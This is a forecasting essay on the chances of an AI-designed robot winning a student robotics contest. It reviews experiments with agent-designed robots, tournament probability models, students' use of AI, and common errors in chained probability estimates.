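| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% | 20% |

The sim-to-real gap fell from 100% to 34% after the correction. Some of that improvement may come from differences in the designs, since the researchers tested different robots before and after. On harder tasks, agents pass less often in simulation, and fewer of the designs that pass also work in reality. At level 3, only one task in five produced a working robot.

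The test was also more lenient than a contest, because one success in up to three tries was enough. But the researchers built only designs that had passed in simulation, so they do not know how many good designs failed there.

### One round of redesign

At the two easier levels, 18 of the 67 designs that passed in simulation failed when built. The researchers sent each failure back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent watched the videos alongside the simulation, wrote a timeline of what went wrong and judged whether the cause was the design, the simulator or the way people had built the robot.

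It could then correct its own copy of the simulator, but software accepted the correction only if the old design now failed in simulation as it had in reality. The new design had to pass the usual test and at least three of five simulations with altered motor speeds, torques and starting positions. The researchers then built and filmed the new design.

This round reduced the failures from 18 to five and raised the share of designs passing in simulation that also worked in reality from 73% to 93%. In one case, Opus 5.5 had designed a robot with spoked wheels that spun uselessly against a ridge. It lowered the simulated friction between the hard plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, and the old design then failed in simulation too. It replaced the wheels with whegs driven by worm gears, which turn slowly but push hard, and the new robot crossed the ridge.

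The agents made larger changes after a real failure than in simulation. Half of the 18 redesigns replaced at least a third of the parts. When a robot failed partway across, the agents usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven robots redesigned in this way crossed. These counts are small and include one robot excluded from the pass rates. The agents started each redesign in a fresh session, which may have made it easier to drop the old concept.

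It is hard to tell how much the videos helped. Two independent attempts with a 73% chance each would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.27² ≈ 93% of cases, which matches the result after redesign. A second attempt without feedback would probably have done worse, because the failures were presumably on obstacles that the agents found harder than average. But Nehme and colleagues report no comparison with agents that redesigned their robots without seeing the videos. They also acknowledge that they did not measure how much the simulator corrections contributed.

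The result also measures recovery on a known course, not success on a new one. Each agent had seen how its robot failed, and the researchers tested the redesign on the same obstacle. The agents used their simulator corrections only for that redesign, and nobody checked the corrections against videos of other robots. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adapting to the task at hand and keeping an ability that helps with later, independent tasks. The MIT redesigns are evidence only of the first. To test for the second, researchers could let agents keep their corrected simulators and notes, give them a new obstacle and count how many of their first builds cross it.

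Recovery is still valuable in a contest because the field and game pieces usually stay the same all season, so a team can keep returning to the task its robot failed. But opponents change, and a fix that works against one may fail against the next. The researchers also did not try the redesign loop on the 11 failures at level 3, which may be closer in difficulty to a contest game.

### A few real trials and many simulated ones

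Experiments on robots with fixed bodies also suggest that agents do best when they alternate between real and simulated tests. In *SimEX*, an agent learned three jobs: putting plates in a container, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. For each job, it practised in simulation and then had five trials, about ten minutes in all, on a real two-armed robot. After each trial, it replayed the run in the simulator, which it corrected until the simulated run matched the real one. It then wrote four possible repairs, tested them in simulation and chose what to try next on the robot.

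The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real tests. An agent succeeded in three of 30 when it used the five real trials without simulation, and in two when it used simulation without real trials. A person had to reset the scene between trials, and the experiment used only one type of robot.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports a similar pattern for plugging in a charger. An agent that could use a simulator at any time while developing its program on the real robot succeeded in all 30 final tests. One that had only the real robot succeeded in 26. One that refined its program only in simulation succeeded in none. Its program could not grasp the plug, probably because the real depth camera had blind spots at close range that the simulated one lacked. Each method had only one development run, so the difference between 26 and 30 may be luck.

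Physical trials take much less human work when robots can reset the scene and check the result themselves. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents set up such a system and then improve robot programs without human help. All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed from about five hours to two. The speedup was only about two and a half times, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's results. A sponsor who builds several contest robots in parallel can expect a similar loss of efficiency.

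In all three studies, a trial meant running a new program on the same robot, which takes minutes. If an agent needs a new arm for the robot, someone has to make and fit it. Five trials in *SimEX* are therefore much less work than five rounds of physical changes to a contest robot.

A fixed body also makes a simulator easier to get right. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) describes a flexible robot arm that succeeded in 73% of simulated attempts at each of two tasks. In just over 20 real attempts at each task, it succeeded 76% and 78% of the time. Those are too few attempts to show that the arm did better in reality, but the gap between simulation and reality was clearly small. Someone designing a new robot has a harder problem because the simulator must be accurate for a machine that nobody has measured yet.

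*Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on designing continuum robots, whose flexible bodies bend like an elephant's trunk when motors pull on internal cords called tendons. When GPT-5 had to produce a complete design in a single attempt, almost none were usable. With up to eight rounds of feedback from a simulator and an AI reviewer, 96.2% of designs were physically valid, but only 26.7% could do their task in simulation after training. Success rates ranged from 79% for pushing a button to zero for brushing a wall with controlled force.

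The researchers built three of the best designs for catching or gripping objects, and all three worked. Because the three were chosen for their performance, their success can't be used to estimate how often such designs would work. Some other designs that did well in simulation could not be built as specified, because their tendons passed straight through parts of the body or their motors were impossibly powerful for their size. The MIT agents could not specify an impossible motor, because they had to use real ones from a fixed stock. A contest team that can buy any motor would need to check that its simulated motor matches one on sale.

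### How many physical iterations to allow

A forecast has to state how many physical iterations the AI may use, because the number changes both the probability of a win and what a win would show. The table compares a hypothetical strong designer, with a 50% chance of producing a winning robot on each attempt, with a weak one, with a 5% chance. It ignores flaws shared across attempts.

| Physical iterations | Strong designer wins | Weak designer wins | How many times likelier the strong designer is to win |
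|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% | 1.1 |

A win with one physical iteration would be strong evidence of engineering knowledge. The AI would have had to choose a good concept, simulate it accurately and anticipate problems such as slipping tyres and loose joints before anyone built the robot. The MIT agents managed this on three quarters of the easiest single obstacles, but the robots they designed to cross all ten obstacles crossed only two to six on the real courses. Designing a contest robot that also has to cope with opponents would be harder still.

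With five iterations, the AI could make serious mistakes and still win, provided it worked out what went wrong. This would mainly test diagnosis and redesign, which the MIT agents did well after a single failure on a known course. Five is also a realistic number for students, who could fit five three-week cycles into a semester.

A win after fifty iterations would show that the AI can sustain a long project and end up with a good machine, but it would be weak evidence of design skill. It would also depend heavily on the sponsor's workshop, since fifty iterations in a 15-week semester means a new version about every two days. The draft criteria's cap of 30 is not much stricter, so the sponsor should publish how many iterations the AI used, because a win on the fourth would be far more impressive than a win on the thirtieth.

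The question must also define what counts as an iteration. If every run of a revised program counts, the AI could use up its iterations in an afternoon of tuning, but if none do, it could tune the program for months. A better rule would set one limit on hardware changes and another on the hours the robot spends running. Robots built in parallel from different designs should each count as a separate iteration, because otherwise a sponsor could build thirty at once and count them as one.

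## From a working robot to a winning one

A robot can complete a task and still lose to a faster one. In the MIT experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24 of the 30 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 23. But when Nehme and colleagues asked each agent for the fastest robot it could design, Opus 5.5's robots were much faster. In simulation, they averaged 1.22 seconds on the easy obstacles that all the agents could cross, while Astra's averaged 3.65. Opus 5.5 had the fastest robot of the four agents on 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers did not build these faster versions, so some might fall apart on a real course.

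### Winning several matches in a row

In a single-elimination tournament, each round halves the field, so the winner among 32 robots needs five straight wins. If a robot has the same chance p of winning each match, and the matches are independent, its chance of winning the tournament is p^5. In a class contest with eight teams, it needs three wins, so its chance is p^3.

Some tournaments use best-of-three rounds, in which the first team to win two matches advances. A team that wins each match with probability p wins such a round with probability p²(3 − 2p).

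| Chance of winning each match | Title among 8 | Title among 32 | Title among 32, every round best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 58% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 87% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 96% |

A robot that wins four matches out of five would win the 32-robot contest only one time in three. For an even chance, it would have to win 87% of its matches, or 79% in the eight-team contest. Longer rounds, such as best-of-three, favour the better team, so they help a strong AI entry and hurt a weak one. A robot with a 40% chance of winning a single match has only a 35% chance of winning a best-of-three.

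### When opponents differ in strength

Real opponents are not all alike, and the weak ones tend to go out early. The Bradley–Terry model, which is widely used to rate players in sports and games, allows for this by giving each competitor a strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A robot's chance of beating an opponent depends only on the ratio of their strengths. It wins 67% of the time if it is twice as strong and 80% if it is four times as strong.

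Suppose an AI's robot is four times as strong as the typical entry in MIT's 2.007 course. In 2016 the course cut 153 robots to 32 before the final evening. If each of those finalists was twice as strong as the typical entry, the AI's robot would have a 67% chance of winning each match against them and a 13% chance of winning the title. A forecaster who compared it only with the typical entry would put its chance of winning the title at 33%.

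Qualifying rounds also let a good robot lose a match and still advance. According to VEX Robotics' *VEX V5 Robotics Competition Override* (2026), the manual for this season's game, each team plays at least six qualifying matches, and up to 16 VEX U teams go on to the knockout. If winning four of six matches is enough to qualify, a robot that wins 80% of its matches qualifies 90% of the time. A high ranking also helps in the knockout. With 12 teams, the top four skip a round and need three wins instead of four, which raises that robot's chance of the title from 41% to 51%. After repeated ties, the higher-ranked team usually advances.

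In some contests, separate teams play together as an alliance. *An Integrated Framework for Team Formation and Winner Prediction* (2024) describes how this works in the FIRST Robotics Competition for high schools, where qualifying matches rank the teams and the top eight become alliance captains. The paper uses a neural network that predicts match winners to estimate how far an alliance would get with each available partner. *Estimating Robot Strengths with Application to Selection of Alliance Members* (2018) covers models, including Bradley–Terry, that add up the partners' strengths on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying them in the formula above. A robot of strength 4 with an average partner of strength 1 would beat an average pair 80% of the time. It would win 89% of the time with a partner of strength 2, and 67% with one of strength 0.5.

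An AI-designed robot could therefore win a title largely because a strong captain picked it. VEX U, VEX AI and Robocon avoid this problem because both robots on a side come from the same team.

### Working every time

A robot's strength depends on both how often it works and how well it plays when it does. The MIT robots crossed their obstacles in 68% of tries at the two easier levels. Those courses had no opponents, so applying the figure to a tournament is only an illustration. A robot that works in 68% of its matches would work in three consecutive matches 31% of the time, and in five 15% of the time.

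This is too pessimistic for a team that tests its robot before the event, because the 68% is an average over good and bad designs. Such a team wouldn't enter one of the 18 designs that never crossed. Without them, the success rate was between 86% (127 of at most 147 tries) and 95% (127 of at least 134). At these rates, a robot would work in five consecutive matches between 48% and 76% of the time. This range is slightly too high, since it includes only robots that had already succeeded at least once.

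It takes many runs to show that a robot is reliable. A robot that works only 86% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Ruling out a reliability of 95% by the same one in 20 standard takes 59 successes in a row. The AI has to stop changing the design early enough to leave time for these runs. A Florida State University team that won the 2026 IEEE SoutheastCon hardware competition tested and tuned its autonomous robot until it succeeded consistently, according to the university's *2026 IEEE Southeastcon Hardware Competition* (2026).

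In a simple model of how reliability and quality of play combine, a robot wins if it functions and its opponent doesn't. If neither functions, each has an even chance, and if both do, the one that plays better usually wins. The table gives the chance of winning one match and of winning five in a row.

| AI's robot | Opponents function 90% of the time | Opponents function 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
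| Functions 68% of the time, beats 80% of working opponents | 57%, then 6% | 69%, then 16% |
| Functions 95% of the time, beats 60% of working opponents | 61%, then 8% | 77%, then 28% |
| Functions 95% of the time, beats 80% of working opponents | 78%, then 29% | 87%, then 49% |

The dependable but ordinary robot does better than the fragile but brilliant one in both columns. Its lead is larger against opponents that often break down, like most of the field Cedarville beat in 2026.

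The model assumes a robot is as reliable in the final as in the first round, but robots wear out. After winning the 2016 final at MIT, the champion told the crowd that the motors were smoking. Teams may have little time for repairs, since VEX gives each one a single three-minute time-out for the whole knockout stage.

### Two finals at MIT

The smoking robot belonged to Austin Brown and specialized in climbing a 60° hill. It launched from a custom platform onto a rail beside the hill and, in the final, made the climb every 1.5 seconds. It won by 1,178 points to 357, Chu reported. The other finalist, Jasmine Lennert, drove carefully and dropped all the cannonballs into the holes in a model bridge. Better driving would hardly have closed such a large gap, because she had no more points to collect at the bridge, while Brown's robot could keep climbing until time ran out.

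The 2017 final depended much more on luck. Robohub's *The Force was strong in this robot competition* (2017) describes a class of 165 students whose robots could score in several ways on a model spaceship, such as dumping toy stormtroopers into a trench or spinning heavy cylinders on the wings. Both finalists chose the cylinders. Richard Moyer's robot, Tornado, scored 960.5 points in every round before the final, the highest score of any robot. In the final it started slightly out of position, missed the cylinder during the high-scoring autonomous period, and lost to Tom Frejowski's robot, which scored 640.

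Tornado would have won if it had repeated its usual score. But Frejowski had also taken more care to keep his robot on course, using one motor to drive both front wheels so that it went straight from the starting box to the cylinder every time. According to Robohub, the most consistent high scorer in these contests has often failed to win.

An AI designer would also need to plan for errors in the starting position, because in the people-as-hands version a person places the robot on the field. A nervous student will probably be off by more than the 1 mm that the MIT simulations allow for. The AI could design a gauge that sets the robot at the right distance from the wall, or a guide that steers it onto the target. VEX lets teams use an alignment aid before a match and suggests that taking five seconds to check the position is acceptable.

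### Strategy as part of the design

Brown's victory depended on which task he chose for the robot, and he had to choose before drawing most of the parts. A designer can compare tasks by multiplying the number of attempts that fit into a match by the points per success and the success rate. Suppose a simple task takes 5 seconds, earns 10 points and works 95% of the time, while an impressive one takes 30 seconds, earns 50 points and works 70% of the time. In a two-minute match, the simple task yields 24 × 10 × 0.95 = 228 points on average and the impressive one 4 × 50 × 0.7 = 140. The designer should also check whether the objects needed for the simple task will run out, as the cannonballs did.

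The design with the highest average score does not always have the best chance of winning. A robot that always scores 100 never beats an opponent that always scores 120. A riskier design that scores 150 in 40% of matches and zero in the rest averages only 60, but it wins 40% of the time. An underdog should therefore take more risks than a favourite, but an agent told to maximise its average score would choose the safer design.

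The next choice is whether to build a specialist or an all-rounder. Both 2017 finalists were specialists. Specialists also suit current agents, which did much worse in the MIT experiment when one robot had to cross every obstacle. Contests with two robots per team allow a compromise. When UT Austin won VEX AI in 2025, its smaller robot was an all-rounder, while its larger one concentrated on climbing a ladder and scoring on the goal at the top. According to UT Austin, its opponents could not score enough in the deciding match to overcome those points.

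The rules sometimes reward teams that can do several tasks. In the August version of the VEX manual, to earn an extra ranking point from the autonomous period, a VEX U team had to score at least 12 pins, put at least two in each of four goals, and finish with a robot in the middle of the field and neither robot touching the wall. A team that specialized in one task could still win matches without that point, but it would probably rank lower.

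Opponents affect the choice too. In 2016 Ty Ingram reached the semifinals with two robots, one of which drove across the bridge and blocked the other side's access to a stack of cannonballs. This achieved little against Brown, whose hill-climber did not need cannonballs. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this well, since it gives each robot a single strength against all opponents. VEX allows defensive play, but a robot may not hold an opponent for more than about three seconds, and referees give the attacking robot the benefit of the doubt in close calls. An AI that copied Ingram's blocking in VEX would therefore gain much less from it.

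Teams can also learn from earlier matches against the same opponent. The 2026 Robocon final was a rematch between two Hong Kong universities. HKU (2026) reports that its team narrowly won the local competition in June, after the Chinese University of Hong Kong forced it into a foul during the match. HKU then gave its driven robot a more aggressive strategy, and in the August final its operator dodged the opponents' thrusts. An AI could have suggested the new strategy after watching the first match, but the operator had to do the dodging.

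Finally, the best strategy may change during the season. *V5RC Override Game Manual Updates* (2026) lists six revisions of this season's VEX manual between June and December. In July the organisers replaced a firm height limit for the last seconds of a match with verbal warnings. In September they dropped the height restriction and restricted scoring on the central goal instead. A team that had built a low robot to satisfy the original limit had given up height unnecessarily. A language model can easily reread the long manual after every revision, which students would find tedious.

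### How well AI chooses a strategy

No published experiment appears to have had an AI read a new contest's rules, choose what kind of robot to build and then play against teams that had made their own choices. The MIT agents were good at improving a robot for a goal someone else had set. When asked for speed, they typically cut the crossing time by 42% to 78%, using larger wheels, different gears or a second motor. In a contest, the agent would have to decide for itself whether speed was worth more than reach or reliability.

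Programming contests offer some indirect evidence. A student writing as Mark (2026) describes using AI in a game-strategy contest over several years. In 2025 Mark worked out the strategy and had ChatGPT write the code, because the models did not yet seem smart enough to offer useful ideas. By 2026 Mark was using Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent and handing over more of the work. This is one person's account, and strategies are easier to test in a software contest than in robotics, where a team may have to build a new arm to find out that its strategy is bad.

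Using coding agents heavily does not guarantee a good placing. Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes how a team of professionals used them for six weeks, around their day jobs, to write a robot controller for the AI for Industry Challenge. The team called the result mixed and missed the top 30.

### When the students use AI too

Students can use the same models, so rival teams may get stronger as AI improves. In the VEX forum thread *Influx of ai slop in vex*, a lead programmer describes good and bad uses of AI during the 2025–26 season. A teammate claimed they could program the whole robot with Claude Code in about 20 minutes and, without having compiled or tested the autonomous code, announced that it was finished. The lead programmer planned the program and wrote the algorithm, and used AI only to type out the code. The student thinks AI lets a good programmer work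 about 20 times faster but can't make a bad programmer good.

Such accounts show that some VEX students use coding agents, but nobody appears to have counted how many VEX U or Robocon teams do. Teams also have a reason not to disclose it, because in July 2026 VEX Robotics explicitly banned using language models to create or improve competition code and engineering notebooks. A user in the thread *Is using AI to code in VEX AI legal?* read the ban as also covering VEX U and VEX AI. The August version of the manual replaced the ban's text with a reference to a separate policy on student work. Enforcement was always going to be light, because VEX told event staff in the July manual not to look for violations and expected that most teams would never have to defend their code.

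University courses may instead encourage AI use. The Australian National University (ANU) has done so in its TechLauncher project course since 2026, provided that students acknowledge it. HKU's dean credited AI for part of the Robocon victory, but the team describes robots that identify targets and plan routes during a match. That AI runs on the robots, and its use doesn't show whether a language model helped design them.

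Students can use the same AI models to improve their own robots, which lowers an AI's chance of winning. Suppose an AI's robot is half as strong as the typical finalist's, so under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 33% of its matches. If better AI models make it four times as strong while the students' robots stay the same, it wins 67% of its matches and a 32-robot title 13% of the time. If those AI models also make the students' robots one and a half times as strong, it wins 57% of its matches and the title 6% of the time. A forecaster who extrapolates only the AI's progress will therefore expect a win too early. The size of the error depends on how much students gain from a new AI model compared with an entry run entirely by AI, which nobody has measured.

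The meaning of "AI beats students" also becomes less clear. If the students use no AI, the result compares the AI's engineering with theirs. Students who use the same model can follow its suggestions and overrule only the bad ones, so in principle they should do at least as well as the AI alone. If the AI still wins, the students may have overruled good suggestions, spent less time or money on the model, or had worse luck. Such a win would be more impressive, but it would partly measure how well the students used their tools.

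Comparing the AI with students from before AI tools existed is difficult because the games keep changing. MIT, for example, gives 2.007 a new theme and game board every year, so winning scores from different years are hard to compare. A sponsor could instead keep an old field and its best robots, and have the AI design a new robot for that game. The old robots would provide a fixed baseline as AI models improve, but the AI might have seen videos of them in training. For a current contest, the simplest way to account for students' use of AI is to ask every team which AI tools it used and for what, and promise that the answers will not affect its score.

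## Putting a probability on the milestone

An AI-designed robot can win only if someone makes a serious attempt, the organisers allow the entry, the robot works and it beats the students' robots. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. However, it is easy to choose misleading estimates, and the result depends on how many entries there are.

### The chain for a single entry

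Let A be a serious attempt before the deadline, with a workshop and enough people to build and test for a season. Let B be an entry that the organisers allow and the sponsor documents well enough to satisfy the resolution criteria. C is a robot that passes inspection and scores dependably in matches, and D is first place. Then

P(win) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

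The inputs below are illustrative. The last column imagines 1,000 equally likely futures and counts how many remain after each step.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.5 | 500 |
| Allowed and documented | 0.7 | 350 |
| Works | 0.6 | 210 |
| Wins | 0.3 | 63 |

The entry wins in 63 futures out of 1,000, or about 6%.

The 0.6 is close to the share of the MIT robots that crossed a single real obstacle after passing in simulation (66%). A contest robot has to do more than cross one obstacle, but its designer can build more than one version. The 0.3 is roughly the chance that a robot with an 80% chance of winning each match wins a 32-robot tournament.

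Much of the doubt in this example is about whether anyone will fund an attempt and whether the organisers will allow it, rather than about engineering. A sponsor who has already committed the money and has the organisers' written permission can leave out the first two steps, which makes the probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of three, because only one of them expects somebody to try.

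### A good story can seem too likely

An AI-designed robot winning some contest by the end of 2027 is at least as likely as any specific story in which one does. In one such story, MIT researchers enter the 2.007 contest next spring, their agent works out that climbing the hill scores fastest, and its robot wins the final. The details may make this story seem more likely than the general statement, but the statement is true whenever the story is.

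Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version of the question, 85% chose the second answer, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

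Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

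Counting cases helps people avoid rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. When a question asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked about 100 men instead, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The column of 1,000 futures in the table above uses counts for the same reason.

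### Too many cautious steps

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also make the forecast far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implies less than 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures would then have implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

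*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, uses this case to explain an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. For example, entering a contest takes twelve steps, from reading the rules to repairs. If a forecaster gives each step an 80% chance of going well, the chance of a working robot is 0.8^12 ≈ 7%. To get the 60% used above, each step would need a probability of about 96%, which sounds overconfident for any single step.

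Forecasters also tend to forget that success at one step is evidence about the next. Suppose AI is equally likely to be good or bad at engineering contest robots.

| | Robot works | Working robot wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engineer | 90% | 36% |
| Weak engineer | 30% | 12% |

Before the event, the chance that the robot works is 60%, and the average of the two winning chances is 24%. But a working robot is three times as likely to have come from the strong engineer as from the other, so its chance of winning is 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 12% = 30%. A forecaster who used 24% instead of 30% would underestimate the final answer by a fifth.

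A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Organisers who refuse an official entry might still allow an exhibition, and a sponsor who fails one year can return the next. The steps should therefore be broad enough to include these routes.

This style of reasoning suits this question, although Yudkowsky recommends avoiding it altogether. The resolution criteria require all four steps, and the evidence for each is different. What happened to the MIT robots, for example, is not evidence of whether a contest organiser will allow an AI entry. Using four broad steps, and imagining at each one that the earlier steps have succeeded, avoids most of the problem.

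Some AI forecasters also reason through a series of requirements. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, citing requirements that included a medical breakthrough, wide adoption and good enough records to measure the change. Anyone who asks such a system about the robot milestone should check whether it has treated optional steps as necessary.

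### Several entries with the same weakness

More entries make a win more likely, but by less than they would if the entries were independent. Suppose a sponsor plans to enter four different contests, with the same illustrative inputs. The sponsor either goes ahead with all four entries or drops the project, and the organisers either all accept AI entries or all reject them. The chance that all four robots compete is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

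Each robot has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance of working and winning. If the four robots' engineering results are independent, there is a 0.82^4 ≈ 45% chance that none wins and a 55% chance that at least one does. Multiplying 55% by the 35% gives 19%.

However, all four robots may depend on the same AI model. Suppose 0.6 is the probability that this model can make a working contest robot at all, so that either all four work or none do. The chance that four working robots compete is 0.35 × 0.6 = 21%. Each then has a 30% chance of winning, and at least one wins with probability 1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%. The overall probability is 0.21 × 0.76 ≈ 16%.

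| What the four entries have in common | Chance that at least one wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the sponsor | 23% |
| The attempt and the permission | 19% |
| Also whether AI can make a working robot | 16% |
| Everything, including whether they win | 6% |

The difference between 19% and 16% is small for four entries, but it grows as entries are added. With unlimited entries, the independent version rises towards 35%, while the version with a shared weakness can never exceed 21%. Simply adding the probabilities is a worse error, because 16 entries at 6.3% each would total more than 100%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses how listing many separate routes to an event can inflate its probability.

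Treating related events as independent has misled courts as well as forecasters. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the Clark case, in which a paediatrician took a 1 in 8,500 chance of one crib death in a family and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Crib deaths tend to run in families, so a second death was much more likely than his calculation implied. The results of one sponsor's contest entries are also related, though using AI models from different companies would make them less so.

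### What past forecasts suggest

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, but less so where the work involves coordinating people and things. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which Cotra runs, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Cotra gave five of them a probability of about 80% and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported in August on how the predictions were doing.

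| Area | Given about 80% | Status in August | Given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not done |
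| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on track. If a forecaster's median date for a capable AI robot designer were December 2030, the same speedup would bring it forward to between August 2029 and January 2030.

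That correction should apply only to the engineering. A contest entry also involves ordering parts, coordinating builders and meeting a fixed deadline, so it is more like the wedding than the mathematics. Cotra thought agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement would matter a lot in a real project of that size. The people-as-hands version is easier than the wedding in one respect, because a willing team carries out the AI's instructions.

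One year's error is also a poor guide to the next year's. Cotra's 2025 predictions were somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark, but lowering the 2026 predictions to compensate would have made them less accurate.

Larger groups of forecasters have also had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, including Cotra, who came third. The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but they put the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies at $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The median forecast was also that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over a later 18-month period, superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated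 AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts of the milestone will probably be less accurate than the benchmark forecasts. The benchmark forecasters could extrapolate from earlier scores, but nobody has a series of past results for AI-designed contest robots.

Some progress in robotics has also come sooner than expected. When Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, he expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Holson told Scientific American that he had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now thought they were at least six years away. He did not shorten the estimate further because making a demonstration reliable takes time. Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but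 he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

A contest demands more of a robot than a demonstration but less than a product. The robot must work on a fixed day against opponents, but only for a few matches on a known field. Holson's experience therefore raises the probability that AI can make a working robot more than it raises the probability that the robot will win.

Rodney Brooks has scored his own predictions every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him pessimistic. He had said that 2025 was the earliest a laboratory robot might carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside a front door, and as of January 2026 he had seen nothing close. He also sees very slow progress on robot hands with fingers and expects that deployed robots will still be far less dexterous than people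 after 2036.

Many of his predictions give only the earliest date for an event, so they remain correct if it happens much later or never. His record is therefore better evidence that progress in physical robotics can be slow than of when a given milestone will arrive. His scepticism matters most for the fully automated version.

The people behind all of these records chose what to predict, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to suit AI. Cotra acknowledges this about the ten milestones. The robot milestone has a clear final test, but much of the work leading up to it is hard to specify.

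Most people are also too sure of their forecasts. About half of the roughly 30 questions in AI researcher Nicholas Carlini's survey, *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini reported in 2025 that, on a question about how well AI would do in competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever happened. He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey. Calibrated respondents would have been right about 90% of the time, so anyone forecasting the robot milestone should give a much wider range than feels natural.

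### Forecasts of related milestones

Other forecasts cover parts of the job. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% probability that by the end of 2030 AI will be capable of more than 99% of the CAD work that people did in 2025. They suggest testing this by giving the AI a detailed specification and comparing its drawings with a professional's. A contest designer must write that specification first, and the MIT agents often left out important requirements. However, a class contest needs only a small fraction of all CAD skills, so AI could win one well before it meets Ren and Khoja's standard.

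They also gave a 75% probability that robots will build a habitable house by the end of 2033, without human help on site. The house must have at least 1,200 square feet (about 110 m²) and meet safety standards like California's. The robots would work from architectural plans, much as a robot building a contest machine would work from an AI's drawings. Success at one would not guarantee success at the other, because building a house involves larger parts and heavier work, while a contest robot has small gears, screws and plugs. Still, a forecaster who shares their view of house-building should probably expect the fully automated version in the early or middle 2030s, not by 2027.

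Ren and Khoja, who are more optimistic than many forecasters, gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 companies will have AI workers that can complete weeks-long projects unsupervised. Such an agent could run a robot team for a semester, so accepting their estimate would justify higher figures for the people-as-hands version than those below.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is relevant because it requires a single AI system to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, as well as pass other tests, including a long conversation test. The median forecast has moved back and forth. It was November 2031 with 1,421 forecasters and April 2030 with 1,499. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% probability of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and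 50% by 2033.

Assembling the model car is similar to the building work in the fully automated version, although a contest robot also needs working motors and wiring. The Metaculus date is probably later than its forecasters would give for the car alone, because the same system must also pass the other tests. The date is of little use for forecasting the people-as-hands version, which doesn't require robotic assembly or a system that can pass those other tests.

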